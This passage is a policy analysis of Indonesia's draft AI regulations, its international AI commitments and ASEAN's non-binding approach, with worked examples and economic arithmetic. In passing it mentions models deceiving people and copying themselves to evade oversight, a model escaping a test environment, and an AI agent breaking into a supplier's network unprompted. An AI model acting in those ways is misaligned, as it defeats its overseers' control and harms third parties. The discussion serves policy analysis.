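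The draft also repeats a plan for a "sovereign AI fund", mainly under Danantara Indonesia, the country's new wealth fund. It proposes tax and similar incentives for AI researchers and measures to address the shortage of skilled workers. Reuters gives no size for the fund and mentions no spending on tests of advanced models. As a presidential regulation, the roadmap couldn't replace the statutes on data protection and electronic transactions, so Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, overstate its effect when they present it as a single legal basis that would replace fragmented rules.

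The government's economic argument is that AI could raise gross domestic product (GDP) by 12%, or $366 billion, by 2030. Reuters, which found this projection in the draft, names no source for it. The same two numbers appear in a 2020 study of Southeast Asia by the consulting firm Kearney, which is probably where officials got them. If so, the projection predates ChatGPT and every measure in the roadmap, so it can't be a forecast of the roadmap's effects.

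The arithmetic is also a reason for caution. If $366 billion is 12% of GDP, then GDP in 2030 must be

$366 billion ÷ 0.12 ≈ $3.05 trillion.

Indonesia's economy was worth about $1.4 trillion in 2024. To reach $3.05 trillion by 2030, it would have to grow by about 14% a year in dollar terms, whereas it usually grows by about 5% a year after inflation. If GDP were a more realistic $2 trillion, a 12% gain would be $240 billion.

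Even the 12% depends on the assumption that using AI makes workers much more productive. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, who oversees the digital ecosystem at Komdigi, cited a study in which around 80% of Indonesians had used AI but its contribution to productivity was only about 13%. Antara News doesn't explain what the 13% is a share of, so the figure is of little use. Edwin argued that people use AI a lot without producing much more, and he offered regulation as the remedy: "This is not about compliance, it is an enabler."

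Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI in Jakarta, was less hopeful. He told Reuters that Indonesia might remain a consumer of foreign products and that the talk of AI in government programmes was so far "all rhetoric".

### The ethics draft of 27 January 2026

The ethics draft contains most of the proposed duties. It covers ministries, users and "sectoral actors", which include data providers, developers, providers and operators. According to *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), a briefing by the Indonesian law firm Makarim & Taira S., a provider is anyone who gives access to AI models and the infrastructure behind them, or builds AI into a product.

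Articles 6 and 7 sort AI into three tiers. The examples come from the appendix and from the law firm's briefing.

| Tier | Test | Examples | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | The use threatens users' safety and human rights | Real-time face recognition in public places without a legal basis; social scoring that decides who gets a service | Prohibition |
| High | The system uses specific personal data, such as health, biometric or children's data, or may significantly affect rights, safety, essential services, jobs or other sensitive areas | Support for medical diagnosis; credit scoring | Closer supervision and a data protection impact assessment |
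| Low | Little or no threat to human rights or public safety | A chatbot that gives office hours; product recommendations in an online shop | Basic safeguards |

The prohibition applies only to uses "without a legal basis", so police could still scan faces in a railway station if another law allowed it.

Sectoral actors must adopt safeguards under eight headings, including fairness, transparency, "avoidance of harm and misuse" and "governance and human control". Article 9 requires them and the ministries to monitor how they apply the principles. A summary of the draft on the legal website Mondaq lists four ways of doing so: companies assess their own systems, people report incidents or suspected ethics violations, ministries report regularly on their sectors, and one ministry runs an integrated monitoring system. The draft contains no detailed technical requirements for that system.

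The self-assessment is a questionnaire about bias, privacy and how decisions are made. Fitrianggraeni and Putri write in their separate briefing on the ethics draft that companies must periodically report the results to the relevant ministry. This would be an advance on ASEAN's Annex A, which a company can fill in without submitting it to anyone. Government bodies would also have to report AI risks, among which Reuters mentions misuse of biometrics, intellectual property violations and deepfakes.

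It is less clear what would happen to a company that ignored the draft's provisions. Makarim & Taira S. find no express sanction in the draft, but their diagram of the complaint procedure includes a step called "Imposition of Sanctions" for when nobody corrects the problem. The most likely explanation is that any penalty would have to come from another law.

Article 10 exempts sensitive matters of national defence and security from monitoring, along with lawful non-commercial testing, development and research. Article 11 gives ministries and sectoral actors two years to prepare. If Prabowo signed on 1 January 2027, they would have until January 2029, the start of the roadmap's last year. Under Article 13, the ministry may set up a National AI Ethics Forum to coordinate the work. The government also plans a National Data and AI Ethics Council, but according to the international law firm Herbert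 Smith Freehills Kramer, it has not yet established one.

None of the three law-firm summaries mentions general-purpose models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Lawyers write such summaries for business clients and leave a lot out, so the omission is only weak evidence about the full text and its appendix. The tiers are better evidence, because they sort AI mostly by its use and the data it processes. The provisions closest to frontier risk are the general headings on misuse and human control, and the "stress testing" that Fitrianggraeni and Putri list among the safeguards. A ministry could use these provisions as the basis for testing hacking ability, but the summaries mention no obligation to do so.

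### A fingerprint check for welfare payments

Suppose a ministry checks fingerprints before paying cash aid to two million households, so that nobody can collect twice. The system is high-risk under the draft because it uses biometric data, which are on the draft's list of specific personal data. Its effect on an essential public service would also be enough to make it high-risk.

The check isn't in the unacceptable tier, since it only compares a person's fingerprint with their own record. It would be if the ministry combined the records with data on people's purchases and online behaviour to calculate who deserved aid, because that would be social scoring.

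In a trial, the scanner rejects 1% of genuine recipients, or 20,000 households. It rejects 15,000 (3%) of the 500,000 households of manual workers, whose fingerprints wear down, but 5,000 (about 0.3%) of the other 1.5 million. A manual worker's household is therefore nine times as likely to lose its payment by mistake.

The draft would help here. A bias test would reveal the difference, and the ministry could let village officials accept an identity card when the scanner fails. Rejected families could also complain, but to the relevant ministry or institution, which for welfare payments might be the same ministry that bought the scanners. The draft would be fairer to them if it sent complaints about a public body to someone else.

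### A frontier model from a foreign company

Suppose a company in California sells Indonesians access to a frontier model through an API. The model writes good Indonesian and can also find and exploit flaws in hospital software.

Suppose a company sells the same AI model to three customers. An online shop uses it to recommend shoes, which is low-risk, and a clinic uses it to help doctors with diagnoses, which is high-risk. The third customer, a criminal, uses it to break into a hospital's billing system, which presumably belongs in the unacceptable tier. The draft would forbid the criminal's use, but the summaries describe no duty on the company to find out before the sale whether its model could carry out such an attack.

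A minister who wanted to cover the Californian model could read the high-risk tier more broadly, since it includes AI that may significantly affect "safety". But the main extra duty in that tier is a data protection impact assessment, which concerns how a system handles personal data. The company could pass it by deleting customers' requests after a day, without reducing the model's ability to hack.

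It is also unclear whether the draft covers the company. The company seems to be a provider, because it gives access to a model, but civil-society groups thought it necessary to propose that "sectoral actors" include those outside Indonesia's jurisdiction. *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (Ramzy M., 2026) sets out their proposals for a further rule on incident reports that Komdigi is writing to implement the ethics regulation.

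In the ministry's version of that rule, a user, defined as someone who uses the AI system directly, can complain to a director general at the ministry or directly to the system's operator. The complaint must name the operator and include evidence. The hospital in this example never used the model, so it would not qualify as a user. It also may not know which model the attacker used, in which case it could not name the operator.

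The civil-society version suits such a case much better. Anyone harmed by an AI system could report it. A company would have to tell the director general about a serious incident, such as a death or widespread disruption of vital infrastructure, within 72 hours of learning of it, even if nobody had complained. If the fault came from someone else's model, the company would have to name the supplier and forward the report. The groups mostly had everyday harms in mind, and cite a media-monitoring project that has counted 123 incidents affecting 162 people since 2022, but their version is close to the incident reporting in the frontier-risk agenda. The main gap is near misses, because their definition requires actual harm or a rights violation. A model that escaped from a test environment and did no damage might go unreported.

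On 12 November 2026, CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that Komdigi was preparing regulation in anticipation of attacks by AI agents. The ministry is working with the national cyber agency, BSSN, to address new and more dangerous kinds of cyberattack. This is the closest that Indonesia's domestic policy has come to addressing a frontier risk. The new rule's importance will depend on whether it places duties on those who build and run agents or only requires organisations to protect their networks.

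Two weeks later Meutya urged data-centre operators to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. She was responding to new American licensing rules for exports of AI chips to Indonesia and four other countries, according to JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). Such checks could expose someone who rented Indonesian servers to run a swarm of hacking agents, but they wouldn't cover the Californian model, which runs on servers abroad.

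On the scale used for the other member states, Indonesia's domestic policy currently counts as setting the frontier-risk agenda aside. Its regulation has only been announced, so, like Malaysia's bill, it doesn't count as a duty. If Prabowo signed the ethics draft as the law firms describe it, Indonesia would join Vietnam under "adapting" because the draft includes incident reporting.

### What existing law already covers

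Indonesia's Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008 (the ITE Law) already makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer system intentionally and without permission. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's computer system commits that crime whether he writes the program himself or gets it from an AI model.

The ITE Law is harder to apply when no human intended the attack. If a logistics firm's AI agent breaks into a supplier's network because that seems the quickest way to finish a task, prosecutors will struggle to find a person who acted intentionally. The supplier could still seek compensation. Eddymurthy, Malessy and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, write that Indonesia has no statutory framework for AI liability, but that a company whose use of AI causes a data breach or an unfair practice would be solely liable. That gives the logistics firm a reason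 to be careful, but the developer, who knows the model best, faces little risk of liability.

The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 applies to public bodies as well as companies. It lets people object to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, so the families whom the fingerprint scanner rejects already have some protection. But enforcement is weak. Four years after the law passed, the government still has to create the supervisory authority through another presidential regulation, which is in draft, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia’s PDP Law Updates*. ABNR adds that the law's implementing regulation is also still in preparation.

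Komdigi's temporary block of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best example of Indonesia using existing powers. The ministry imposed the block in January 2026 after people had used Grok to make sexualised fake images of real people without their consent. It restored access conditionally some weeks later, once the company had promised better safeguards. The ministry needed no AI statute because it could already block online services that spread prohibited content.

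The ministry acted quickly and a foreign company responded, which is more than ASEAN's guides have achieved. But officials could see the harm in this case because the images were circulating in public. A model's ability to help with a pathogen isn't visible in this way until someone uses it, and the power to block websites doesn't let officials demand test results. Blocking is also crude, because if Indonesian clinics and banks had built the Californian model into their systems, cutting it off would harm them immediately, so officials would hesitate to do it.

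### The argument over a statute

In a September 2026 editorial, The Jakarta Post welcomed the two drafts and praised Komdigi for choosing flexibility over the European Union's heavy penalties. It also argued that executive orders and administrative decrees alone are "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential". The editorial described harms that are good reasons for a statute but are not frontier risks: cloned voices in scams against the elderly, political deepfakes, biased lending and the use of artists' work without permission.

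Dedy Permadi, a lecturer at Universitas Gadjah Mada and a former special staffer at the communications ministry, disagreed in late October. "The absence of regulation right now does not mean we are falling behind," he said, according to The Jakarta Post. In his view, until the president signs the regulations, the ITE Law can deal with AI-made pornography and the data protection law can deal with stolen personal information.

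Dedy is right about his own examples, and the Grok case supports him. His claim covered only certain kinds of misuse for a limited time, and it doesn't extend to dangerous capabilities. It also weakens with every postponement, since a stopgap that seemed reasonable in mid-2025 has now lasted almost a year and a half.

Some of the people closest to the drafts don't want them to be much stricter. Hammam Riza chairs KORIKA, an organisation for cooperation on AI research and industry that helped with the drafting. In September 2025 he urged caution about sanctions, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025). Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of the parliamentary commission responsible for communications, has called for specific AI regulation that is clear and adaptable, according to a research brief by DPR RI (2026), the House of Representatives. "Regulation" in Indonesia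 can mean a statute or something below it, so he could support either.

Flexibility is a better argument for a presidential regulation than speed, which is the usual one. A president can change the risk tiers without a parliamentary vote when models improve. Indonesia's experience has weakened the argument for speed, since Vietnam's parliament passed an AI statute while Komdigi was waiting for a signature.

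To address frontier risk, parliament could pass a short statute that lets a named agency demand a developer's test results, suspend access to a model and fine a company that conceals a serious incident. The president could then set the capability thresholds by regulation and revise them every year. Komdigi's current drafts would supply the welfare and privacy rules, but parliament would have to grant the agency its powers.

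## Indonesia's response to frontier-risk agendas abroad

Indonesia has twice joined international texts that describe catastrophic risks from AI more plainly than its domestic drafts do, judging by lawyers' and reporters' accounts of those drafts. In the five statements compared below, all from 2026, its own representatives instead ask for access to AI, a role in writing the rules and independence from any single power. None of the statements mentions weapons, severe cyberattacks or loss of control.

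A joint text is weak evidence of what any one government thinks. Diplomats word it to suit everyone, and a government may sign because it agrees, wants an invitation to the next summit or sees no downside. A minister's own statements are better evidence of a government's priorities, although ministers also adapt to their audience.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Indonesia, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and called it "especially urgent" to understand these risks and how to address them. Fourteen months later, Indonesia and the rest of ASEAN accepted a guide that placed much the same risks under "Future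 Consideration".

The declaration requires little of Indonesia. The countries planned to develop "respective risk-based policies", including tools for safety testing and expertise in the public sector, but recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. They also placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of frontier systems, who were mostly American or Chinese.

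Indonesia made its most specific endorsement six months later, on 22 May 2024, when it joined the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers of 27 countries, including the Philippines and Singapore, recognised that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They also described models that evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. The statement easily meets the first of the four signs of action, which is naming a frontier risk.

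The ministers then described what governments should do about it. The table compares their main points with Indonesia's position in late November 2026.

| What ministers agreed in Seoul | What it means for Indonesia | Indonesia's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments have a role in setting frameworks for the risks of frontier models developed or used in their jurisdictions | Rules for foreign models that people use in Indonesia | An unsigned ethics draft that sorts AI mainly by its use and data |
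| They have a growing role in promoting outside tests of risky frontier models developed in their jurisdictions | Very little, since no Indonesian company is known to build such models | No known frontier developer to test |
| They plan to help identify thresholds beyond which risks would be severe without safeguards | A contribution to defining dangerous capabilities | No thresholds in the law firms' summaries of the ethics draft |
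| They plan to share good practice and test data through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions" | An agency with something to share | No known AI safety institute |

The first row is the most important because it makes the use of a frontier model a matter for the government of the country where people use it. Indonesia joined this text, so its government would contradict it by treating frontier models as a problem only for California. But recognising a role is a much weaker commitment than promising to act by a certain date.

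The ministers' only deadline was for proposals on thresholds, which they hoped to have ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The joint statement from Paris, which Indonesia also signed, concentrated on open, inclusive and sustainable AI and set no thresholds. The whole group failed to set them, so the omission is little evidence about Indonesia in particular.

Indonesia could contribute to the last row without a large laboratory. The ministers wanted testing methods that take account of different languages and cultures. Ten people at an Indonesian university could test whether models refuse dangerous requests in Javanese and Sundanese, and share the results with Singapore's institute. They would need some training in handling dangerous material, and probably an agreement with the models' developers.

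Indonesia did not sign another text from the same summit, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which leaders adopted a day earlier. Ten countries and the European Union signed it, and Singapore was the only Southeast Asian signatory. The same eleven parties adopted the summit's main declaration at a small leaders' session, so Indonesia probably had no opportunity to sign, and its absence isn't evidence that it refused.

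In January 2025, Indonesia became a full member of BRICS, which also includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In Rio de Janeiro that July, BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance that gave the United Nations the central role and emphasised development and access to the technology. This is another joint text, but its themes are much closer to what Indonesian officials say on their own.

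### The Shanghai organization

On 16 July 2026, Indonesia joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body China had proposed a year earlier. Antara reported that Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai three days after President Prabowo ordered the signing at a cabinet meeting. The president can evidently act quickly on AI when he wants to, although signing an agreement others drafted is easier than settling domestic rules with several ministries.

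Twenty-nine countries signed that day, including Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. Brunei and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have therefore signed. The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (2026) did not include Singapore, which has done the most about frontier risk, in its September list of Southeast Asian members.

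According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an independent organization headquartered in Shanghai. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary is vague about what members must do, and mentions no membership fee, voting rule or duty to test models. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim.

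WAICO is legally separate from the United Nations, although Airlangga's statement that it was established "within the framework of the United Nations" makes it sound like a UN agency. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the agreement and records who has joined.

It isn't clear whether Indonesia has completed the process. Klerk, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree approving the agreement and may have confused the two. Under Indonesia's treaty law of 2000, ratification requires either a statute or a presidential regulation. If the WAICO agreement needs ratification, it may be another AI document awaiting Prabowo's signature.

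Indonesia's position is also unclear in Pax Silica, the rival initiative that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and other AI infrastructure. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (2026) reported in July that Indonesia had joined months earlier. In September the same newspaper counted 24 signatories, and the only Southeast Asian ones it named were Singapore and the Philippines. The reports probably conflict because Indonesia was still negotiating. According to JawaPos' *Indonesia Jadi Pendiri Organisasi AI Dunia*, Airlangga said Indonesia was "involved" in Pax Silica and "in process there".

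Airlangga denied that the two initiatives were in conflict, saying that WAICO concentrates on using AI and Pax Silica on the wider industry behind it. He called Indonesia's approach "multisource" and gave cooperation with a British chip company as another example. Ali Abdullah Wibisono, who teaches international relations at the University of Indonesia, similarly says that Pax Silica builds supply chains while WAICO builds members' capacity. On either account, membership of both would bring Indonesia chips, training and investment, but would not provide testing of what a new model can do to, for example, a hospital's network.

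By August, both powers were pressing for more than that. *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry* (Sajid, 2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked his Indonesian counterpart, Sugiono, to help make WAICO a success. Washington was reportedly planning to warn signatories of its "AI Opportunity Statement" against joining initiatives with incompatible requirements. Indonesia has long called its foreign policy "free and active", meaning it avoids alliances but takes part in world affairs. Such pressure makes it harder to treat safety testing as purely technical, because the best-equipped partners are in countries that also want Indonesia's political support.

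### Five statements in Indonesia's own words

Airlangga made four of the five statements within two days in July, all about WAICO. Satria Wibawa, Indonesia's deputy permanent delegate to UNESCO, made the fifth in a Paris speech, which El Balad reported.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker and occasion | What he asked for or warned about | Themes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Airlangga, written remarks before the signing | Indonesia as a "principal actor, instead of a mere market" | Sovereignty |
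| 16 July | Airlangga, statement in Shanghai | A smaller AI divide; direct involvement in global governance | Access, inclusion |
| 17 July | Airlangga, meeting with President Xi Jinping | An open AI ecosystem; a part in shaping WAICO; data centres at home | Access, inclusion |
| 17 July | Airlangga, press conference | Keeping up with AI; no monopoly by one power; a say in the rules | Access, sovereignty, inclusion |
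| October | Satria, UNESCO's executive board | Protection of local cultures and of creators' rights | Present harms |

Access and inclusion in rule-making appear in three statements each, technological sovereignty in two, present harms in one and catastrophic risk in none.

Airlangga's most practical concern was access. "The benefit of joining WAICO is to ensure Indonesia does not fall behind," he said, according to Antara's *Indonesia joins WAICO as founding member to boost AI development* (2026). WAM's *Indonesia ready to support open, inclusive AI ecosystem* (2026) reported that he told Xi Indonesia wanted to use AI in farming, renewable energy and digital health care, but needed data centres to do so. Indonesia's fear of falling behind is reasonable. Okolo and Raji name Jakarta among emerging AI hubs, but also describe researchers leaving such places for better pay and computing power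 elsewhere.

RRI's *Indonesia Ready to Collaborate with WAICO to Develop Global AI Ecosystem* (2026), a report by Indonesia's state radio, says WAICO aims to use open-source AI to narrow the digital gap. Anyone, whether an Indonesian start-up or a criminal, can download an open model, adapt it and run it without asking permission, and the developer can't recall the copies. A government that wants more open models therefore has a stronger reason to check them before release, but neither Airlangga nor RRI made that connection.

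The remarks on sovereignty were about who controls the technology. In the written remarks, published in Antara's *RI to participate in China's initiative AI cooperation, WAICO*, Airlangga presented membership as a way for Indonesia to be more than a customer. The next day he said he wanted AI "not monopolized by any single power". WAICO may help with that politically, but an organization based in Shanghai won't obviously spread ownership more widely. Okolo and Raji report that China already holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, though patents are a rough measure and exclude much of what makes a model good.

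Indonesia's case is strongest on inclusion. As Okolo and Raji point out, the OECD's AI principles and similar texts gained influence without most countries of the "Global Majority", their term for the marginalised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Airlangga said Indonesia had a chance to shape WAICO's policy and institutions as a founding member, but he didn't say what policy it wanted. Indonesia could, for example, propose that members warn each other when an AI agent breaks into a system in another member's territory. That would give it influence over a rule useful to countries without frontier developers.

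Satria's speech was the only one of the five that concentrated on harm. He argued that AI should serve culture and shouldn't redefine a people's identity without their participation, and he raised the issues of intellectual property and authenticity. These problems, such as an image generator reproducing a Flores weaver's patterns, are present harms rather than frontier risks.

Airlangga repeatedly used the word "safe", together with "trustworthy" and "ethical". In Shanghai he said Indonesia should help ensure that AI develops in a "healthy, beneficial, safe, and equitable manner". That wording could cover catastrophic risks, but it could equally refer to accurate medical advice or fewer scams. He also called AI a neutral tool, meaning that it was non-political and that Indonesia needn't choose a side. That is a sensible diplomatic position, but the comparison with a tool fails when an AI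 agent breaks into a network without being asked.

The sample is too small to establish what Indonesia's government as a whole believes. An economics minister at the launch of a cooperation body will naturally talk about growth and cooperation, and a delegate to UNESCO about culture. The sample also leaves out Indonesian speeches at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi and BRICS meetings, any of which could contain a warning about frontier models. Still, a deputy minister from Komdigi attended the July press conference on global AI governance, which would have been a natural place to mention frontier risk if it had been a high priority for the delegation.

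### Reactions to the events of 2026

Airlangga spoke in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, probably too early to be responding to it. The clearest later reaction came in November, when Komdigi announced that it was working with the cyber agency BSSN on rules against attacks by AI agents. That was four months after the break-in and two months after Australia's prime minister disclosed the hack of a government agency. The timing suggests a connection, though Komdigi may also have been responding to ordinary criminals who use agents.

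Sugiono signed the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime for Indonesia in New York on 24 September. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026), an opinion article, explains that police currently may wait months or years for electronic evidence from another country, which gives criminals time to move money and destroy servers. The treaty is meant to speed up the sharing of such evidence. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect and had three when Indonesia signed.

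The treaty would be useful after some frontier-AI attacks. If a criminal rented a server in another country and used an AI agent to lock the records of a hospital in Surabaya, Indonesian police could ask that country to preserve the server's logs before the criminal deleted them. But the treaty's offence of illegal access requires intent, so, like Indonesia's ITE Law, it has a gap when an agent attacks without instructions.

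The signature is poor evidence of a response to frontier AI in any case. Governments negotiated the treaty over five years and adopted it in December 2024, and Indonesia was involved throughout, as rapporteur of the negotiating committee. The article's reasons for joining are mainly online scams and gambling, and the roughly 5.5 billion cyberattacks that Indonesia registered in 2025. That number works out at about 174 a second:

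5.5 × 10⁹ ÷ (365 × 24 × 3,600) ≈ 174.

Most of these must be automated probes that accomplish nothing. A total like this can't show whether AI is making serious attacks more common, because an agent that shuts down a hospital counts the same as a harmless probe.

Indonesian commentators have noticed the debate among frontier developers. The September editorial in The Jakarta Post mentioned both OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States and the concern that AI could speed up its own development. The editorial gives the newspaper's view, not the government's.

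The sources for this report don't include notices by BSSN itself, the central bank (Bank Indonesia) or the financial services regulator (OJK), so they don't show how these bodies reacted. Finding nothing in their public documents wouldn't prove that they had done nothing, because cyber agencies often warn only the organisations at risk, and bank supervisors can tell banks privately to repair their systems. Better evidence of a response would be an order to banks to fix serious software flaws within days because AI now finds them faster, or an exercise in which BSSN's staff defend a payment system against an AI agent.

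### Why the record counts as setting aside

Overall, Indonesia's response amounts to setting the frontier-risk agenda aside. It has named frontier risks in joint texts, and its digital ministry has mentioned attacks by AI agents. But it has no known programme to test frontier models and no duty in force aimed at frontier risk. Thirty months after the Seoul statement, neither the law firms' accounts of the ethics draft nor the five statements abroad include the thresholds or tests that ministers discussed in Seoul.

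Indonesia has yet to put any of the agenda's tools to another use, so its response doesn't count as "adapting" under a classification based on tools. Judging by its stated aims, WAICO isn't a safety institute. One could still argue for "adapting" because Indonesia's representatives have kept the summits' language about safe AI and used it to ask for data centres and a role in decisions. The response doesn't seem to be localization in Acharya's sense either, because that requires the core of the foreign idea to survive. The core here is finding out what a model can do before someone gets hurt, which Indonesia's statements leave out.

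Komdigi's November announcement is the best evidence against the verdict, because it concerns a danger that Indonesia chose to address at home without a summit communiqué prompting it. If the final rule required companies to test their agents for hacking ability or report break-ins, Indonesia would have named a frontier risk and imposed a duty aimed at it. That would move it straight to "taking up", ahead of Vietnam and Malaysia. But Komdigi has already missed several dates for its AI roadmap, so an announcement without a published draft isn't enough to change the classification.

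## Why ASEAN prefers flexible, non-binding rules

ASEAN's two guides create no legal duties, and the law firm Makarim & Taira S. found no explicit sanctions in Indonesia's ethics draft. Officials, lobbyists and scholars give five main reasons for this light-touch approach: ASEAN's consensus rule, its members' unequal capacity, competition for investment, a wish to stay compatible with American, Chinese and European rules, and uncertainty about a fast-changing technology.

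The guides are non-binding, and even a company that follows them keeps a lot of freedom. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics is also non-binding, but it rejects social scoring outright. A reason for making the guides non-binding may therefore not explain why their content is mild.

| Explanation | What has to be true | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | At least one member would block a binding text | The same members agree to a binding text on a related subject |
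| State capacity | Weak administrations can't enforce AI law, so common rules have to suit them | A state with middling institutions legislates and the best-equipped one doesn't |
| Investment | Governments believe that strict rules drive investors away | A government that wants AI investment passes strict rules anyway |
| Compatibility | A binding rule would tie members to one power's model and cost them trade with the others | Members copy one power's binding model without much trouble |
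| Uncertainty | Nobody yet knows which rules would work | Governments make little effort to find out, or ignore new evidence |

### Consensus and the digital-trade treaty

Suppose each of the eleven governments had a 90% chance of accepting a legal duty to test frontier models, and each decided independently. The chance that all of them would accept is

0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31.

Under majority voting it would be over 99.9%. So even when nearly everyone is fairly willing, consensus makes a binding rule unlikely.

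But governments bargain with one another rather than deciding independently, and bargaining can produce binding rules. ASEAN's members signed DEFA, a legally binding agreement, on 14 November 2026, after negotiations that began in September 2023, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*. The agreement covers AI, among other subjects. Members negotiated both DEFA and the guides by consensus, so consensus alone can't explain why the guides are voluntary.

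DEFA was easier to agree on for at least two reasons. First, it benefits members who might otherwise have objected. The OECD expects Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam to gain the most trade from it, according to Head Topics' *ASEAN Signs Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). Second, it is flexible. Countries that are ready can start particular projects while others wait, and UA.News' *ASEAN signs first digital economy agreement*, which relays a report by the broadcaster CNA, mentions exceptions for privacy standards, commercial confidentiality and national security.

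A duty to test AI models would give members much less to bargain with. The benefit of testing is hard to see because nobody notices a cyberattack that was prevented, whereas a trader in Laos notices when an electronic invoice saves a day at the border. Each member would also benefit from its neighbours' tests even if it didn't pay for its own. And the ASEAN Charter lets some members go ahead before the others only on economic commitments.

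A weaker version of the consensus explanation therefore still holds. Consensus makes binding rules slow to negotiate and more likely on subjects where every member expects to gain. DEFA took 38 months to negotiate, whereas ASEAN produced its generative-AI guide within a year of announcing it.

Even this version lacks direct evidence, because there is no public record of any member vetoing a binding AI rule. The closest thing to an attempt at such a rule was the Philippine plan for a regional legal framework. BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, a consultancy's note to business clients, described the plan in 2024 as a sharp contrast to Singapore's approach. When the Philippines became ASEAN chair, it promoted AI for small firms instead. It may have expected Singapore to object or may have lost interest, and outsiders could not tell which.

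The consensus rule also can't explain members' domestic policies. Indonesia can legislate without its neighbours' consent, and Singapore's framework was already voluntary when ASEAN borrowed it.

### Capacity and Vietnam's law

Fong thinks that a more ambitious text than the 2024 guide "would miss the mark", because ASEAN has no central legislature and its members differ widely in digital skills and regulatory experience.

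The differences are large. Fong reproduces World Bank percentile rankings for 2021, which give the percentage of countries that score below a given country. ASEAN's high-income members averaged 89.0 for rule of law and 90.9 for regulatory quality, while Myanmar was at 5.8 and 11.5. In Indonesia, about 57 million people lacked reliable internet access in 2025, and the country needed 9 million more technology workers by 2030, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI struggles with regulatory, infrastructure gaps in AI adoption* (2025).

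Capacity doesn't decide which ASEAN members legislate first. Singapore has the most, but Vietnam has the region's first AI statute. In the same rankings, Vietnam scored 48.6 for rule of law and 38.0 for regulatory quality, well below the averages for ASEAN's upper-middle-income members (57.5 and 63.9). Indonesia was also ahead of Vietnam on the index of government readiness for AI that Fong uses, but its president still hasn't signed either draft.

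The capacity explanation is still defensible if it concerns enforcing laws rather than passing them, because a state that can pass a law may not be able to afford the inspectors to enforce it. The Vietnamese law took effect only in March 2026 and relies on suppliers to classify their own systems, as one would expect in a state with few inspectors. If Vietnam's regulators haven't investigated any suppliers by 2028, the capacity explanation will be much more plausible than it is now.

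Even then, a lack of experts would be a reason to make rules simple, not voluntary. A state with few experts can still require companies to report serious incidents, because the companies do most of the work of reporting.

### Competition for investment

Officials have come close to giving this reason. In October 2023, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* quoted an official who called the guide "guardrails" and added, "We still want innovation." Technology executives told Reuters that the approach suited business because it limited compliance costs in a region whose laws were already complicated. According to Fong, ASEAN stressed when it released the guide that it was putting business innovation ahead of other considerations.

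Indonesia has a particular reason to worry about investment. It has moved more slowly than Singapore and Malaysia, which have attracted billions of dollars from technology companies, according to the Reuters story in The Telegraph India. Microsoft promised Indonesia $1.7 billion in 2024 for cloud services and AI. Juwita (2026) writes in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* that the two draft regulations set broad principles while seeking to attract investment in talent and infrastructure.

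But vague rules can also put investors off. *Businesses seek AI regulatory clarity as caution hampers investment* (Khalisha, 2026) reports that some technology firms in Indonesia keep personal data out of their AI models to reduce legal risk, although this makes the models less useful. These firms complain that they don't know what the rules are. Abel Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warns the Indonesian government against "prescriptive mandates" but says businesses need clear rules before they can invest with confidence.

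A short binding law could satisfy both requests, so the investment argument defends Indonesia's policy less well than its supporters assume. It may still describe their motives correctly, because governments act on what they believe about investors. Vietnam also competes for technology investment, and its parliament evidently didn't think a statute would deter companies.

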